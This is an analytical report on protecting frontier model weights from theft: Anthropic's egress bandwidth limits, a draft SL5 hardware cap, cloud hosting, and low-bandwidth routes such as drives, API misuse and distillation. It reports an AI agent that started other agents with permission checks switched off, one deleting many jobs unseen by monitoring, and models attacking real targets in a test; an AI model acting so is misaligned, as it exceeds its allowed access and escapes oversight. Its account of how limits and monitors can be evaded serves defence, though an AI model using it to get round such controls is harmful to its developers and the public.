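In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began limiting outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its model weights. It has publicly explained what the limits are for but not how strict they are. A draft standard for the highest security level calls for a firmer limit that relies on slow hardware. Neither measure stops a thief who doesn't need to send a large file over the network.

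### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary commitments that ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Many followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic called the limit on egress bandwidth a "more unique, experimental control".

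The limit applies to data leaving the "secure computing environments where AI model weights reside". A low maximum rate slows any copying, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

In its 2025 announcement *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary". It expected to reach rates so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its systems, but evidently had not reached them yet.

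In the security appendix of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic dropped the word "preliminary" and wrote that the egress limits make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". It repeated the sentence in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. This is a weaker claim than the 2025 goal, since a slower theft can still succeed. It is unclear from the wording whether Anthropic lowered the rate in between.

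Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), the report again includes bandwidth limits among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six.

"Multi-terabyte" presumably refers to the weights as Anthropic stores them. A thief could probably use far less data, and Anthropic hasn't said what size it assumes when it sets the limit.

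Anthropic says it redacts such documents partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Secrecy makes an alarm harder to evade, because a thief who knows the threshold can stay below it. Secrecy matters less for the cap on transfer speed, which slows the thief either way. Keeping the cap secret also prevents outsiders from calculating how long a theft would take.

Anthropic has not published what the limits cost. It did report that the limits made engineers work out how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as unfinished work. It did not say whether the bandwidth limit had any exceptions, but a single one could defeat it. An exempt connection at 1 gigabit per second would carry the 0.15 TB copy in 20 minutes.

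Anthropic described bandwidth limits as a step toward keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Its first public plans for testing such networks, in *Previous goals* (2026), included a project to simulate them "at very small scale" and measure the effect on productivity. In May 2026 the company wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

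By October 2026, Anthropic (2026) had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It reported no results, but planned to deploy isolated inference systems "in the near future". Inference is probably easier to isolate than research, because an inference system needs fewer tools and connections than a team of researchers.

Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether outputs in its production service came from a particular set of weights. To do this, it began signing all of its internal token traffic so that it could detect alterations. The signing has caught one harmless fault so far. Anthropic says it aims to detect an attacker who modifies a model. A similar check could also make it harder to send out stolen data in place of answers, as in the verification method that Rinberg and colleagues tested. Anthropic hasn't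 claimed this benefit.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover state programs that specifically target the company, or insiders with access to systems that process weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer could yet withstand the most sophisticated attackers. These statements do not show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta limit outbound traffic in a similar way.

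### The physical cap in the draft SL5 standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant for the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. According to the group's *About* page, about 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants AI infrastructure to withstand attacks by leading states by 2028 or 2029.

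The draft adapts 43 controls from a catalogue that NIST publishes for US government systems. Control SC-7(10) covers preventing data from leaving through a network boundary. NIST's general explanation mentions devices that inspect traffic and check that it follows the expected format, but such a device has to detect something wrong with the stolen data. The SL5 Task Force adds a requirement that organisations must physically limit the outbound bandwidth of their "Weight Enclaves", using hardware that enforces a fixed maximum. This works even when nobody can tell stolen data from legitimate data.

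A weight enclave is an isolated zone for machines that need direct access to the weights for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into how the model works. It sits inside a larger air-gapped network. In the SL5 Task Force's *Security architecture*, the enclave contains only the software it needs and runs only explicitly allowed code.

The first revision concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, which organisations have to plan years ahead. A physical cap on egress needs the same early planning. A company can change a software limit in an afternoon, but to impose a physical cap it may have to redesign a data center that relies on fast outbound lines for checkpoints or daily work.

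The cap also restricts how a developer can train. The SL5 Task Force requires each enclave to stay within a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers have to go by encrypted drive. The task force gives a speculative example of sites that train separately and exchange their updates by drive once a day, but leaves open whether such arrangements are practical.

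Delivering 2 TB a day on drives moves data at an average of 185 megabits per second, 1,850 times the rate of a line capped at 100 kilobits per second. The drives would therefore become the main way out of the enclave, and protecting them would matter more than the line's exact speed.

A physical cap works only if the weights are much larger than everything the enclave needs to send out. At 100 kilobits per second, copying out NVIDIA's 22.1 GB model would take 20 days, compared with 463 for the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model. Making the smaller theft take 463 days would require a cap of about 4.4 kilobits per second, or roughly 90 words of uncompressed text per second for the entire enclave. A small, dangerous model with many users would need other controls, such as answer verification or hardware that cannot output the weights.

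### Where the limit sits

A limit is only as strong as the thing an intruder has to control to remove it:

| Where the limit sits | What an intruder must control to lift it | How the developer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server that holds the weights | Administrator rights on that server | With a command |
| Switches, routers or firewalls outside the server | The equipment's management system, or an account that can change its settings | With a settings change, perhaps after a second person approves it |
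| A separate link that cannot go faster | The building, because someone has to replace or add hardware | With a site visit and new equipment |

Software on the server is the weakest place to enforce an egress limit because one break-in can give the intruder both the weights and control of the limit. A limit there still stops an intruder who has stolen an ordinary user's password but lacks administrator rights. This is realistic, since many intruders start with a stolen account.

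Limits enforced by network equipment still work after an attacker takes over the server, but they depend on the security of the accounts that manage the network. Anthropic's limits are probably of this kind, since it describes them as "network-level restrictions". It requires privileged cloud users to log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the attacker has valid credentials. Both controls would help protect those accounts. Anthropic also runs automatic tests to confirm that machines can't exchange traffic when they shouldn't, which can catch a limit that an engineer has removed by mistake.

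Even an administrator can't speed up a slow physical link remotely, so a thief who wants a faster one needs someone on site. The limit covers only that link, however, so the defender has to make sure data has no other way out of the building. This is why RAND wanted hardware-enforced limits at SL4, together with constant testing to see whether data can get past them.

All three kinds of limit work better with monitoring, which often has gaps. rud.is recounts an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring of AI use didn't cover any of this activity, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. The gap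 was in the monitoring of AI agents, not network traffic, so the incident doesn't show that a bulk transfer would have gone unnoticed. But a thief copying files slowly would not leave a sign as obvious as missing jobs.

### Models hosted by several cloud providers

Anthropic offers its main models through its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the February 2026 report. A thief needs only one copy, so the least protected platform largely determines the risk. If each of four platforms had an independent 1 percent chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of a theft from at least one would be 3.9 percent. If one platform's chance were 10 percent instead, the total would be 12.7 percent, and making the other three perfectly secure would lower it only to 10 percent.

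Hosting with a cloud provider also changes who can lift an egress limit. The provider owns the network equipment, writes much of the software that runs it and employs the people who can enter the building. A developer can set bandwidth limits through the provider's tools, but someone who controls those tools could remove the limits. Using a slow physical link instead would require a separate area of the provider's data center, and a busy model service needs more bandwidth than such a link allows.

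*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had committed to resisting corporate espionage teams, and the essay argues that these must include teams at the hosting companies, and that Anthropic probably could not stop them. The argument depends on how well a provider's internal controls hold against its own staff, which outsiders have little way to check.

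Anthropic's 2025 report requires partners to implement "equivalent security controls". Its examples include multi-factor authentication, protection against insiders, and approval before anyone gets access to deployed models. They don't include bandwidth limits, although the list may be incomplete. According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its attack surface was expanding as it took on computing power from providers with uneven security.

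A developer can control more of this itself by building data centers, but it then has to guard them. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platform, explaining that both mattered more as its own construction progressed.

### Routes that need little or no bandwidth

**Storage devices.** The 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. In 2025, Anthropic considered attacks that included stealing devices from its offices and coercing employees. Its ASL-3 standard does not cover insiders with access to systems that process weights, the people best placed to copy them. The isolated prototypes of 2026 also left most physical security for later.

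An intruder who can send questions to a model can misuse it without stealing its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. rud.is reports that Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning of the access, and that they did not get the weights. People can also misuse a model through ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that attackers who use AI can work faster and with fewer resources.

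Safeguards on the model itself have to deal with this kind of misuse, and they can fail too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but the fault had also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught.

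A model that acts on its own can also do damage with little outbound traffic, because commands to another computer are short and would pass easily under a limit meant to hold back terabytes. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity test 122 times on several models with internet access. According to rud.is, a model took action against real targets in ten of the runs. The models had fewer safeguards than in normal use, so the rate is weak evidence of what would happen with ordinary customers.

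**Imitation through the public interface.** A competitor can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic counted such an attempt as successful if the competitor gathered roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model improved on coding, cyberattack or biology tests. At 10,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts take up about 200 MB, 1/750 the size of the 0.15 TB copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

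Anthropic tries to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It summarises the model's reasoning before customers see it, and a smaller model paraphrases the text that Claude Fable 5 writes between its uses of software tools. When Anthropic tested these measures by training models on the altered transcripts, the models gained clearly less skill in coding and cyberattacks, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. According to rud.is, it also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as protection against imitation improves, because other ways to use the model without safeguards become harder.

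**Algorithmic knowledge.** RAND's researchers found that training techniques have no "size defense", and a limit that protects weights well can still let out a lot of text. A line capped at 100 kilobits per second carries about 1 GB a day, or 180 million words, so a company's notes on how it trains its models would probably fit into the first day's traffic. Unlike someone who stole the weights, a thief with only the notes would still need the data and computing power to train a model, so the notes are most useful to rival companies and states, which can afford both.

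### The public record of stolen weights

As of late 2026, no company appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from one of its closed frontier models over a network. In the two best-known leaks, the developer had already let the weights out of its own systems, so an egress limit on those systems would have made no difference. Meta's LLaMA spread online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a quantized copy of an older model.

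The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the limits work. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice or decide not to announce it. There is also no failed attempt on record to learn from.

Anthropic's (2026) proposal for AI legislation classifies any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". A law that required developers to report such incidents would add at least the thefts they detect to the record.
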